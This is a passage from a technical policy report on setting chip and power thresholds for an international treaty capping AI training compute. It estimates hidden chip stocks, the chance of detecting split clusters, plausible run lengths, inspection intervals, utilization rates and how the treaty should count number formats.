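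Smuggled chips differ from hidden data centres because they could run openly once in China, where selling or using them is legal. Export controls also rely mostly on paperwork and company checks, whereas a treaty could put inspectors in the few factories that make these chips. The smuggling still shows how much hardware can evade a weak system, and those chips would already be in China if a treaty came into force tomorrow.

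Outsiders have only a rough idea of China's total computing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two tallies, both near 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's figures imply about 2 million, but they leave out computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, which at least one of the ChinaTalk tallies includes. ChinaTalk's demand-based estimate depends heavily on the assumption that 20 percent of the chips are busy at any moment. The article gives 10 to 30 percent as a plausible range, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. That range is too wide for anyone to detect a missing 10,000 chips by subtracting the known chips from the estimated total.

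#### What the missing stock does to the threshold

The assumed size of an undetected cluster affects the per-chip threshold less than one might expect. A million H100s running for a year at 40 percent utilization could do 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, twelve times the highest published cap. But nearly every per-chip threshold in the base case already covers an H100, so lowering the threshold would do nothing about these chips. They are missing from the register, and the only way to find them is to keep better records.

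The records would have to be very accurate. Eighty H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, so under that cap a register of 20 million H100-equivalents could miss only four in every million. Under a cap of 10²⁷ it could miss 80,000, or 0.4 percent, which is still a far smaller error than in any public estimate. Inspectors with access to factories and sales ledgers should do much better than outside analysts. Their job is easier because ownership is concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies held 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025. Even so, it is hard to see how any register could get its error down to four in a million, so a treaty with the lowest cap would have to rely partly on finding sites.

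The stock gives no comparable bound for chips that the treaty exempts. Nobody keeps a register of them, so every exempt chip in a country is in effect unaccounted for.

### Several sites in one run

If developers can split a training run between buildings, the size of one building no longer limits N. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run, and that violators would have a reason to split runs this way once a treaty prohibited large runs. A site of that size draws about 5 megawatts, half the satellite limit, and twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips. Splitting a run reduces its efficiency, which the formula counts under η.

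Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers may need to monitor even fairly small data centres, and that they should concentrate on tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Only a handful of companies operate at the critical points of the supply chain, whereas a search has to cover a whole country. This is sound advice for covered chips, but it can't help with exempt ones, which the treaty doesn't require anyone to track.

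More sites mean more chances of discovery. If verifiers have a probability q of finding any one site, and the searches are independent, the probability that they find at least one of k sites is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q at 5 percent, verifiers would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one of twenty sites. The table shows how many sites would raise that chance to 90 percent.

| Chance of finding any one site | Sites needed for a 90% chance of finding at least one | Chips, at 5,000 per site |
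|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 1,150,000 |
| 5% | 45 | 225,000 |
| 10% | 22 | 110,000 |
| 25% | 9 | 45,000 |

N therefore depends on how much risk the parties will accept. If each small site has a 10 percent chance of discovery, parties that want a 90 percent chance of catching a violation have to assume an N of about 100,000. If they accept a 50 percent chance, seven sites are enough, and N falls to about 35,000.

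Nobody seems to have good values for q. Koopmanschap and Barten grade how well each detection method works at four facility sizes, but attach no probabilities. The nearest published figure is for chip smuggling. Epoch AI assumes, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that authorities and journalists had detected between 10 and 80 percent of diverted chips, with a median of 25 percent. This figure shouldn't be used as the chance of finding a 5-megawatt building, because it is a guess about shipments, where catching one repeat offender exposes earlier deals. A real q would also rise the longer a site operated.

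The assumption of independence is even weaker, and it could be wrong in either direction. Sites in one programme share suppliers, staff and a budget, so finding one may lead to the rest. But if satellites cannot distinguish a 5-megawatt site from a hotel, they will miss all twenty, and running twenty sites is hardly riskier than running one. A single informant may matter more than all the figures in the table, and five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review include protections for whistleblowers.

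### A limit in watts

Because satellites and utilities detect heat and electricity, the formula works better with a limit in watts than with a number of chips. Let P be the largest power, in watts, that a site or group of sites could draw without detection. Then the threshold applies to the number of operations per second that a chip does for each watt:

e* = C / (P × T × U × η)

With 10 megawatts, one year, a utilization of 0.4 and no loss from distribution, the denominator is

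10⁷ × 3.15 × 10⁷ × 0.4 × 1 = 1.26 × 10¹⁴

and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP gives e* = 7.9 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per watt, or 7.9 GFLOP/s per watt (one GFLOP/s is a billion operations per second). Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of 10,000 H100s to 10 megawatts allows each chip one kilowatt, including its share of cooling and networking. An H100 therefore manages 990 GFLOP/s per watt, and e* is about 1/125 of that.

One kilowatt per H100-equivalent is a low estimate. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, and an H100 alone is rated at 700 watts. The AI Index totals reported by Business Today, 29.6 gigawatts for 17.1 million H100-equivalents, come to 1.7 kilowatts each. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 5,800 H100-equivalents, not 10,000. The threshold e* doesn't change, but a drafter comparing a chip with it has to include the data centre's power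 overheads, or the chip will look two or three times more efficient than it is.

The next table compares three data-centre chips, using the makers' ratings and Epoch's factor of two. The V100 was NVIDIA's main AI chip from 2017. The EPYC 7763 is an ordinary server processor that AMD introduced in 2021. Its 64 cores each do 32 operations per cycle at 2.45 billion cycles per second, which gives a total of about 5 TFLOP/s on 32-bit numbers.

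| Chip | Speed (TFLOP/s) | Power with overheads (watts) | GFLOP/s per watt | Chips on 10 MW | FLOP in a year, U = 0.4, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 | 1,400 | 710 | 7,100 | 8.9 × 10²⁵ |
| V100 | 125 | 600 | 210 | 16,700 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| EPYC 7763 | 5 | 560 | 9 | 17,900 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |

The V100 is an eighth as fast as an H100 but more than a quarter as efficient, and its efficiency is 26 times the threshold e* of 7.9 GFLOP/s per watt. The server processor runs at 5 TFLOP/s, below the base case's p* of 7.9 TFLOP/s, so the test in chips would exempt it, but the test in watts would cover it because its 9 GFLOP/s per watt is slightly above e*. The two tests disagree because 10 megawatts can run nearly 18,000 of these processors, and the test in chips assumes only 10,000.

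This is too close to the threshold to decide either way, and assuming no loss from distribution greatly overstates the processor's performance, since 18,000 of them would have to exchange data over a network. Newer server processors are further above the threshold because, since 2023, Intel has included circuits for the matrix arithmetic that AI uses, which raise peak 16-bit speed more than tenfold for about the same power.

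A higher cap removes the difficulty. At 10²⁵ FLOP, e* is 79 GFLOP/s per watt, well above the EPYC's efficiency and well below the V100's. At 10²⁶ FLOP, e* is 793, and 10 megawatts of H100s would fall just short of the cap. Pooling several sites lowers e*. Twenty 5-megawatt sites draw 100 megawatts in total, so for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, e* falls to 0.79, which even a decade-old server processor would exceed.

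A limit in watts also stays accurate for longer than one in chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a data centre with 199,000 H100-equivalents using 237 megawatts for computing, and projects 904,000 using 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Power per H100-equivalent would fall from 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44. Ten megawatts of such hardware would therefore go from 8,400 H100-equivalents to nearly 23,000 in two years, while the building would look the same from above, so a treaty that set the detectable size at 10,000 H100-equivalents would be out of date before its first review conference.

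Efficiency alone is a poor rule, though. Phone and laptop chips are designed to save power, so many would exceed e* even though it would take an enormous number of them to fill a 10-megawatt hall. The measure is most useful for checking N for each class of chip that could plausibly fill a hall.

### Why N differs between chips

For any one class, two limits apply at once. A state can't use more chips than it can obtain, or more than it can power without detection. If w is the power that one chip needs, with overheads, then

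N = the smaller of (chips available) and (P / w)

If the register works, the number of chips available should be the tighter limit for recent accelerators. Older chips are harder to judge because Epoch AI's sales data begin in 2022 for NVIDIA, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other three designers it tracks. Epoch can leave out earlier sales because newer chips account for most of the total computing power, but older chips still matter under a treaty with a low cap. A state with only 5,000 V100s left, less than a third of the number that 10 megawatts could run, could still perform 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year.

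Epoch's count leaves out ordinary chips, such as server processors and consumer graphics cards, and there seems to be no comparable inventory of them. They clearly outnumber AI accelerators, though. PC makers sell more than 200 million machines a year, while the world's entire stock of AI accelerators was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Any large country has more server processors than a hidden hall could power, so only P / w matters for that class.

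Neither limit is much use for desktop computers. They sit in offices that already have enough electricity and air conditioning, so their power use doesn't reveal them, and a large country has tens of millions of them. N is then the number of desktops a state could put to work on one job without anyone reporting it. Koopmanschap and Barten's range of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents describes halls of AI accelerators. It can't be used as a count of desktops because it reflects a limit on cooling, whereas the limit for desktops is how many people could be involved before someone reports the work.

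A drafter could reasonably run the test for hall-sized clusters at 10 and 100 megawatts, and treat desktops separately with a deliberately large N. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, almost no chips would be exempt at 100 megawatts on efficiency alone. Whether ordinary processors can stay outside the treaty then depends on how much of their speed they keep when thousands of them train the same model.

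## How long an undetected training run could last

The base case assumed that a violator had one year. The run duration, T, could last only as long as the run remains both worth continuing and unnoticed, so it is the shorter of those two times. A treaty that slows AI progress lengthens the time a run remains worth continuing.

### Why a longer run stops paying

Nobody spends ten years training one model, because a rival who started in year nine with newer chips, better algorithms and more money would overtake them. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a formula. Suppose a developer has a fixed sum to spend on chips and needs the model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives more days of training, but on worse chips. If the computing that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g_H, a run of length T that ends on that date achieves a total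 proportional to

T × e^(−g_H × T)

Lengthening the run raises the first factor at a proportional rate of 1/T and lowers the second at a rate of g_H. The total peaks where these rates are equal, at T = 1/g_H. In 2022, price-performance was doubling every 2.46 years, which makes g_H 0.281 and the best length about 3.6 years. Better algorithms and growing budgets also reward waiting, so their rates are added:

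T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_S and g_I are the rates for software and investment, and each rate is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the current factors at 1.37 for computing per dollar, 3 for algorithmic efficiency and 3.5 for spending on the largest runs. Their logarithms are 0.315, 1.099 and 1.253, which add up to 2.667, so T is 0.375 years, or about 4.5 months.

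Rahman assumes that under the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted, hardware would grow by 6 percent a year, software by 50 percent and investment by 3 percent, which gives a training run of about 740 days.

So a treaty that slows progress has to guard against longer runs. With 10,000 chips and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, lengthening the run from 4.5 months to 740 days lowers p* from 21 to 3.9 TFLOP/s. Most of the remaining limit on run length comes from the rate of software improvement, which is also the rate the draft is most intended to bring to zero. If software improved by only 20 percent a year, T would be 3.7 years, and if it stopped improving, T would be more than 11 years.

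MIRI defends the draft's cluster threshold by arguing that a 730-day run would be unusual. That defence is weaker if Rahman's assumptions hold, because a run of that length would then be close to the best choice once the treaty was in force.

The limit is also soft. A run twice as long as the formula recommends still achieves 74 percent of the best result, and a run half as long achieves 82 percent. These percentages measure computing adjusted for better algorithms, but the cap counts raw operations. A given set of chips always performs more raw operations in a longer run.

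### Whether the limit applies to a state

Documented runs are much shorter than two years. Epoch AI looked at 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest when it came out, and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year. It puts the longest useful run at 8.6 months, with a range from 6.1 to 14.2, and expects real runs to reach that length around May 2027. (This estimate leaves out growing budgets, because developers can now add newly bought chips in the middle of a run.)

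Individual cases are shorter still. Rahman cites 54 days for Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. At 40 percent utilization those chips would have needed about 68 days, so the 54 days may cover only part of the run. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 has 35 billion active parameters (Microsoft AI, 2026). According to Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, Microsoft trained its base model on about 33.6 trillion tokens with up to 8,192 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips. That is about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times the lowest proposed cap. The training would take about eleven days at 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, or three weeks at half that utilization.

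These runs are short because their developers had plenty of chips and competitors to beat, so they are weak evidence of how long a government with few chips and no product to launch might train.

The formula may also not describe how developers behave. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, which came out of a 2023 mentoring programme at Epoch, tested it on 95 past runs. The longest, from 2019, lasted six months. Developers used chips that were on average two and a half years old, which roughly halved the computing they got per dollar, and the data showed no general trade-off between a run's length and the quality of its hardware. The study concludes with more than 95 percent confidence that developers had not chosen run lengths the way the formula assumes. In a later reply on the same page, a member of Epoch's staff agreed that developers mostly weigh further improvement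 against the disadvantages of a late release, but still expected an upper bound of about a year to hold while progress continues at its recent pace.

The assumption that waiting brings better chips is doubtful for a state in breach of a treaty. If the register works, the state can't buy newer covered chips, and exempt chips can't be faster than p*. Its rate of hardware improvement may therefore be close to zero. That alone changes the limit on the run's length little, because even with no growth in hardware or investment, software progress of 50 percent a year gives a limit of about two and a half years.

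Software upgrades during a run matter more. The formula assumes that a developer fixes the training method at the start, so a long run ends with an outdated one. In comments on a repost of *The longest training run*, readers objected that developers routinely save a model during training and can resume with better algorithms. To the extent that they can do this, developers who start later lose their advantage, and the natural limit on run length rises.

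A state that fears the treaty will collapse, or that a rival is also cheating, may want a result within months, but a drafter can't rely on a violator being in a hurry. Two years is a reasonable starting value for T, and any reduction should be based on the chance of detection.

Hardware failures don't shorten an undetected run much. Rahman puts Meta's 419 hardware failures in 54 days at one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, even if every failure destroyed an irreplaceable chip, a cluster would still have 70 percent of its chips after 740 days and would lose only about a sixth of its total output.

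### When detection sets the limit

A longer run gives informants, analysts and inspectors more time to notice something. Rahman accepts that this pushes a violator toward shorter runs, but points out that a shorter run needs more hardware, and so more sites and money, which also attract attention. The stronger effect determines whether a drafter has to plan for a short run on more hardware or a longer run on less.

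The simplest model gives an undeclared cluster a constant hazard, λ, the rate at which outsiders find it. The probability that they have found it by time T is

1 − e^(−λT)

If the parties want a 90 percent chance of detection before a run finishes, they have to plan for runs of up to 2.3/λ. Suppose the hazard also grows with the number of chips:

λ = λ₀ × (N / 10,000)ᵇ

Here λ₀ is the hazard for a cluster of 10,000 chips, and b measures how quickly visibility grows with cluster size. The per-chip threshold depends on N × T, which is proportional to N to the power 1 − b. If b is below 1, a larger cluster does more computing before discovery, so a short run on a large cluster sets the threshold. If b is above 1, a long run on a small cluster sets it. If b equals 1, cluster size doesn't affect the threshold.

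The table shows how many chip-years a cluster could supply if outsiders have a 90 percent chance of finding a cluster of 10,000 chips within a year and no run lasts longer than 740 days.

| Cluster size (chips) | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,030 | 2,030 | 2,030 |
| 7,000 | 8,400 | 10,000 | 14,200 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 31,600 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

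Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and the base case's utilization, the largest entries in the three columns give p* values of 2.5, 7.9 and 5.6 TFLOP/s, respectively. The worst case is a run of less than four months on 100,000 chips when b is 0.5, and a two-year run on about 7,000 chips when b is 2.

The value of b probably depends on the detection method. For separate sites of the same size that outsiders search for independently, the hazards add, so b is 1. For a single hall, b should be well above 1 near 10 megawatts, where the cooling equipment becomes distinctive. For human sources, b may be below 1. Scher and Thiergart list spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors, and the number of people who could talk matters for all of these. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, but a hall with ten times the chips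 hardly needs ten times the staff. Large, fast runs are therefore the greater concern if a treaty relies mainly on informants, while small, slow runs are the greater concern if it relies on satellites.

The table's bottom row is somewhat too pessimistic about the verifier's chances. Outsiders can notice a cluster while it is still being built, and a cluster of 100,000 chips takes longer to build than one of 7,000. If they would probably find the larger cluster within four months, only part of that time is left for training.

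Assuming a constant hazard makes detection look more certain than it is, because it implies that outsiders will eventually find every cluster. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines how evidence builds up at a site whose power use the verifier can already measure. Its test adds up evidence from many short windows of the power record and keeps the risk of a false accusation below a chosen level however long the verifier watches. In one set of trials, the disguised runs that were hardest to recognise set off the alarm in 8 to 20 percent of windows, against 1 percent for an innocent facility, so the test would eventually catch them. But for 25 runs the evidence did not grow on average, and the test would never flag them.

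An undeclared building may pose the same problem, since a second satellite image of an ordinary-looking roof adds little to the first. Suppose one cluster in ten gives outsiders nothing to find. With the hazard used in the table, the chance of detecting a cluster of 10,000 chips would be 81 percent after one year and 89 percent after two, and it would never reach 90 percent. Detection would then set no limit on T at a 90 percent standard, and the drafter would have to rely on the two-year limit from the economic argument.

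No one has measured λ or b for an undeclared training site. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has modelled secret AI projects under an international agreement, writes in *Additional research for Plan A* that its team's intuitions about this differed and that it remains substantially uncertain. A drafter should compute p* for several values of λ and b and use the lowest result that the parties consider plausible.

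### What inspection intervals can do

Scheduled inspections give a firmer limit at sites that inspectors can enter. If each visit has an independent 70 percent chance of revealing a prohibited run, two visits have a 91 percent chance. If inspectors come every three months, at least two visits will fall within any run of six months or more, so the drafter can set T at six months for those sites. In the base case, that raises p* from 7.9 to 16 TFLOP/s. With yearly visits, T would be two years and p* would be about 4 TFLOP/s.

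This works only where inspectors know that a site exists, however often they inspect. For unknown sites, the nearest equivalent is a periodic search of a whole country's satellite images and electricity records, but each search would be much less likely to succeed than an inspection, and successive searches would tend to miss the same buildings. A drafter may therefore use the shorter T for known computing centres full of exempt chips, but has to keep the longer T for undeclared sites.

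A run can also fit between two visits. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* raises this as a weakness of any system of periodic inspections. Shorter intervals force a violator to use more chips, but how much this helps inspectors depends on the cap. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes 80 H100s if the run lasts a year and 320 if it lasts three months, which is still a small number. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a three-month run would need 320,000, which would be hard to overlook. If chips keep records of past work, as Shavit proposes, a later visit can still reveal a finished run. The model would already exist by then, but the risk of discovery would deter some violators.

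The number of visits is also a matter for negotiation. The United States and the Soviet Union argued over how many on-site inspections a ban on nuclear tests would need each year. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts that each side's number reflected how much uncertainty its government was willing to accept, and that neither number came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection. The 90 percent standard used here is also a choice about how much uncertainty to accept.

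### Runs that stop and resume

Sevilla and colleagues describe how a developer could stop a run, save the model and the state of the training process, and continue later on different hardware. A treaty therefore has to count every operation used to train a model, across all sessions, sites and owners.

Lockwood lists three successive training stages for the Microsoft model, of 30 trillion, 3.4 trillion and 150 billion tokens. With 35 billion active parameters, these come to about 6.3 × 10²⁴, 7.1 × 10²³ and 3.2 × 10²² FLOP. The first stage alone exceeds a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. But if a treaty treated each session as a new run, a developer could split that stage into ten sessions of 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, each under the cap. California's SB 53, which defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, is a partial precedent for adding sessions together because it includes later fine-tuning in the total,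 as a reader of MIRI's post on thresholds points out.

Cumulative counting also makes T the total time that chips spend on one model, so a six-month pause does not reset it. An inspector who finds a hall idle learns only that nobody is training there that day, so visits have to cover stored records and saved models as well as current activity.

Developers who declare a run should have to state where its starting model came from and how many operations had already gone into training it. The draft's allowance of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models has to be a shared total for each model and everything derived from it. If it applied separately to every new version, ten rounds of permitted training would add 10²⁴ FLOP.

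## How much of a chip's rated speed reaches the training run

Utilization, U, was 0.4 in the base case. Published values range from about 0.13 to 0.6, depending on the model, the chip, the developer's skill and what the developer chose to count.

### What utilization counts

Developers usually report model FLOP utilization (MFU). They calculate it by multiplying the operations the model needs per token, about six per active parameter, by the tokens processed per second, then dividing by the chips' combined rated speed. An H100 at 40 percent MFU does 396 trillion useful operations per second.

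Hardware FLOP utilization also counts repeated work. Training produces intermediate results that are needed later in the same step but often don't fit in memory. A developer can discard them and recalculate them when needed, which adds about two operations per parameter to the usual six. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) timed both approaches on 512 of NVIDIA's A100s, the H100's predecessor, with a trillion-parameter model. A step took 94 seconds with full recalculation and 71 seconds with a method that repeats very little. The faster method had an MFU of 56 percent, so the slower one had about 43 percent. Hardware utilization was about 57 percent in both cases.

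A treaty should therefore say whether repeated operations count toward the cap. If they do, U can be up to a third higher than MFU, and p* falls by up to a quarter. But repeating operations doesn't improve a model, and counting them would penalise developers whose chips have little memory. It seems better to count by the six-operations formula and use MFU for U.

MFU also leaves out the time when a run has stopped or is redoing lost steps. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), a study of training costs on a 64-chip cluster, corrects for this by dividing a model's operations by both MFU and goodput, the share of elapsed time that goes into steps the run keeps. Since T in the formula for p* is elapsed time, the matching input is

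U = MFU × goodput

### Measured values

The highest figures for very large runs come from dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A 530-billion-parameter model reached 54 percent on 2,240 A100s in the 2022 tests. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 55 percent for MegaScale, a system that the Chinese company ByteDance used to train 175-billion-parameter models on 12,288 chips.

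The chips that trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B averaged less than 50 percent utilization. They would have reached 50 percent if they had done the whole run in the 54 days that Rahman cites, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own account, describes those 54 days as a snapshot of the training period.

Most large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the model into small networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. These models have lower utilization. Huawei reports 30 percent on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). The speeds NVIDIA published for two Chinese models in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) work out to 30 to 34 percent in 16-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA forced every expert to receive the same number of tokens in these benchmarks, so a real run would probably do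 somewhat worse.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes the best-documented recent training run. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters, and Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens with 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. The run took 21.9 days and used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the lowest proposed cap.

| Model | Design | Chips | MFU | Source |
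|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530 billion parameters | Dense | 2,240 A100 | 54% | *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* |
| 175 billion parameters | Dense | 12,288 GPUs | 55% | *The Ghost in the Datacenter* |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Mixture of experts | about 6,000 Ascend | 30% | *Pangu Ultra MoE* |
| Qwen3-235B | Mixture of experts | 256 H100 | 32% | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
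| DeepSeek-V3 | Mixture of experts | 256 GB200 | 34% | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
| Beam | Mixture of experts | 6,144 GB300 | 18% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

Beam settled at 21 percent of rated speed but averaged 18 percent because each restart began slowly. Its goodput was 77 percent, so U was 0.18 × 0.77, or about 0.14. Dividing the run's total operations by the chips' rated capacity over the 21.9 days gives nearly the same answer, 0.13. Reflection also used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days, which a violator in a hurry would not do.

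Ordinary jobs do no better than these large runs. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on a group of NVIDIA's internal clusters averaged about 20 percent of the chips' rated speed over two weeks, when 35 to 50 percent would be healthy. The average over 608 jobs on H100s was 25 percent.

But many low values come from mistakes that a developer can fix. One team in the same study had left a debugging setting on, and turning it off raised utilization 2.5-fold. Huawei raised its utilization from 19 to 30 percent by improving its software. A state that can't get more chips has a strong incentive to make similar improvements, and may have two years to make them.

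Some high values are wrong too. Pedersen and colleagues describe a 288-chip job for which the software reported an MFU of 54 percent while counters on the chips showed 26 percent. The software had assumed the experts were four times their actual width, and the corrected MFU was 18 percent. Such an error is less likely for dense models, where the six-operations formula is hard to get wrong, so the 54 and 55 percent figures in the table are probably sound. An inspector checking a declared run should still read the counters instead of relying on the developer's figure.

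### Memory bandwidth and older chips

A chip can't process data until it arrives from memory. An H100 can do 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second but can move only 3.35 trillion bytes per second to or from memory, so it has to do about 295 operations per byte to reach its rated speed. An A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second and move 2.04 trillion bytes per second, so it needs only about 153 operations per byte.

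Whether training meets that requirement depends on the size of the matrices it multiplies. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes 2n³ operations. The chip has to read both matrices and write the result, which is 3n² numbers at two bytes each, or 6n² bytes, so it performs n/3 operations per byte. The H100 therefore needs matrices with at least about 890 rows, and the A100 needs at least about 460.

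The main matrices in a large dense model have thousands of rows, so multiplying them keeps either chip busy. Other steps, such as adding two lists of numbers, do less than one operation per byte and leave most of the chip idle. A model with small experts does smaller multiplications and more of these other steps. In NVIDIA's measurements, matrix multiplication took about 70 percent of the running time for Llama 3 405B and less than 50 percent for DeepSeek-V3.

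When memory bandwidth is the limit, an H100 loses a larger share of its rated speed than an A100. For work that does 100 operations per byte moved to or from memory, an H100 could reach at most 335 TFLOP/s, or 34 percent of its rating, while an A100 could reach 204 TFLOP/s, or 65 percent. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in practice, with MFU falling from 60 percent on A100s to 41 percent on H100s because computing speed had grown faster than the speed of moving data within and between chips.

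An older chip may well have higher utilization than a newer one. An A100's rated speed is 0.32 of an H100's, but at the utilizations Fernandez and colleagues measured, its effective speed is 0.46 of an H100's. A drafter who applied the H100's utilization to every chip would therefore underestimate the A100's effective speed by about a third. Raising the assumed utilization U from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the per-chip threshold p* for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP from 7.9 to 5.3 TFLOP/s.

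The next table gives the same ratio for other kinds of chip, using the makers' ratings. The RTX 4090 is a gaming card. The EPYC 7763 is the server processor from the comparison in watts, and its speed is for 32-bit numbers.

| Chip | Speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 | 3.35 | 295 |
| RTX 4090 | 165 | 1.01 | 164 |
| A100 | 312 | 2.04 | 153 |
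| V100 | 125 | 0.90 | 139 |
| EPYC 7763 | 5 | 0.20 | 24 |

On this measure the gaming card is about as well balanced as an A100, and the server processor has far more bandwidth for its speed than any of the others. Memory bandwidth therefore doesn't justify a low U for either. But the ratio sets only an upper limit on U, and the utilization figures above all come from data-centre accelerators. A drafter would need measurements on gaming cards and server processors before discounting their speed, and until then should assume full utilization for both. η accounts for the slow connections between these chips.

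### Waiting and restarting

Chips in a large run exchange results during each step, so every step takes as long as the slowest chip needs. Meta found that a single slow chip could hold up thousands of others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, warns that scattering a job at random across a 512-chip cluster can also make it two to three times slower.

Adding chips can also make each one spend more of its time waiting. When Fernandez and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,048 H100s instead of 128, the speed of each chip fell by 37 percent, but its power use fell by only 6 percent, from 658 to 620 watts. For the threshold in watts, a waiting chip therefore takes up nearly as much of a site's hidden power supply as a working one.

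That loss was measured on a small model with one simple way of dividing the work, and Fernandez and colleagues found that other ways recovered some of the speed. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) reports going from 384 to 12,288 Intel GPU tiles (two per chip) on the Aurora supercomputer while keeping about 90 percent of the speed per tile. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) estimates by simulation that three-month runs on H100s could grow to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP before utilization dropped below 80 percent of what a single chip can sustain. All the published caps are lower, so for data-centre chips with good links, a drafter has no strong reason to reduce U as the assumed cluster grows.

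Model size may matter more under the lowest cap. In the 2022 tests on A100s, MFU rose from 42 percent for a 22-billion-parameter model to 56 percent for a trillion-parameter model. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow about 7.6 trillion tokens of training for the smaller model but only 170 billion for the larger, far too few to train it well. A violator aiming for a useful model just above that cap would probably choose a size closer to the smaller model's, for which an MFU of 0.4 is a fair estimate if the design is dense.

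Experienced developers lose little training time to failures. Meta spent more than 90 percent of its 54 days on useful training, despite 466 interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 95 to 97 percent for a recurring job on about 32,000 chips. Reflection did worse at first. Its run needed 103 restarts, and a typical one took about an hour, including ten minutes to resume and most of the rest to regain speed. After the company fixed the main causes, goodput reached 92 percent for the last fifth of the run. The operators of a long covert run would have time to make similar repairs, so the later figure of 92 percent is safer to use.

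### Number formats

An H100's 8-bit mode doubles its 16-bit speed, and NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, including the GB200 and GB300, add a 4-bit mode rated at four times their 16-bit speed. TPP is the same in every mode, but how the lower-precision modes affect p* depends on how the treaty counts operations.

The draft by Scher and colleagues counts all operations either as 16-bit equivalents or without conversion, whichever total is higher, so a 4-bit operation counts as one full operation, just as an 8-bit one does. The table shows the rating at which 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. It assumes that the treaty still rates chips by their 16-bit speed, that each halving of the bit length doubles the speed, and that U stays at 0.4.

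| What the cap counts | Format of the run | 16-bit rating needed (TFLOP/s) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every operation | 16-bit | 7.9 | 127 |
| Every operation | 8-bit | 4.0 | 63 |
| Every operation | 4-bit | 2.0 | 32 |
| 16-bit equivalents only | Any of these | 7.9 | 127 |

Counting only 16-bit equivalents, as in the last row, would give every number format the same threshold in TPP, so a treaty could state it without further conditions. But a developer could then do 4 × 10²⁴ operations in 4-bit arithmetic under a cap of 10²⁴. If the resulting model were nearly as good as one trained in 16-bit, the cap would effectively be four times as high. This is a good reason to count every operation in full, even though it makes the chip threshold harder to state.

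The draft's rule can overstate the speed of chips that compute in wide formats. If the conversion follows bit length, as TPP does, a 32-bit operation counts as two. The EPYC processor's 5 trillion operations per second would then count as 10 trillion, which puts it above the p* of 7.9 TFLOP/s, although the chip does no more operations than before. A treaty could avoid this by counting a 32-bit operation once when it only does the work of a 16-bit one.

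#### The speed gained in practice

Narrower number formats speed up training much less than they raise a chip's rated speed. On GB200 chips, NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 benchmark ran at 857 TFLOP/s in 16-bit and 1,048 in 8-bit, a 22 percent increase, although the rating doubles. Utilization fell from 34 percent of the 16-bit rating to 21 percent of the 8-bit rating. Applying a 22 percent gain to the base case lowers the 16-bit rating needed from 7.9 to 6.5 TFLOP/s, whereas a doubling would lower it to 4.0. A drafter who combined the 8-bit rating with a utilization measured in 16-bit would overestimate the chip's 8-bit training speed by about 64 percent.

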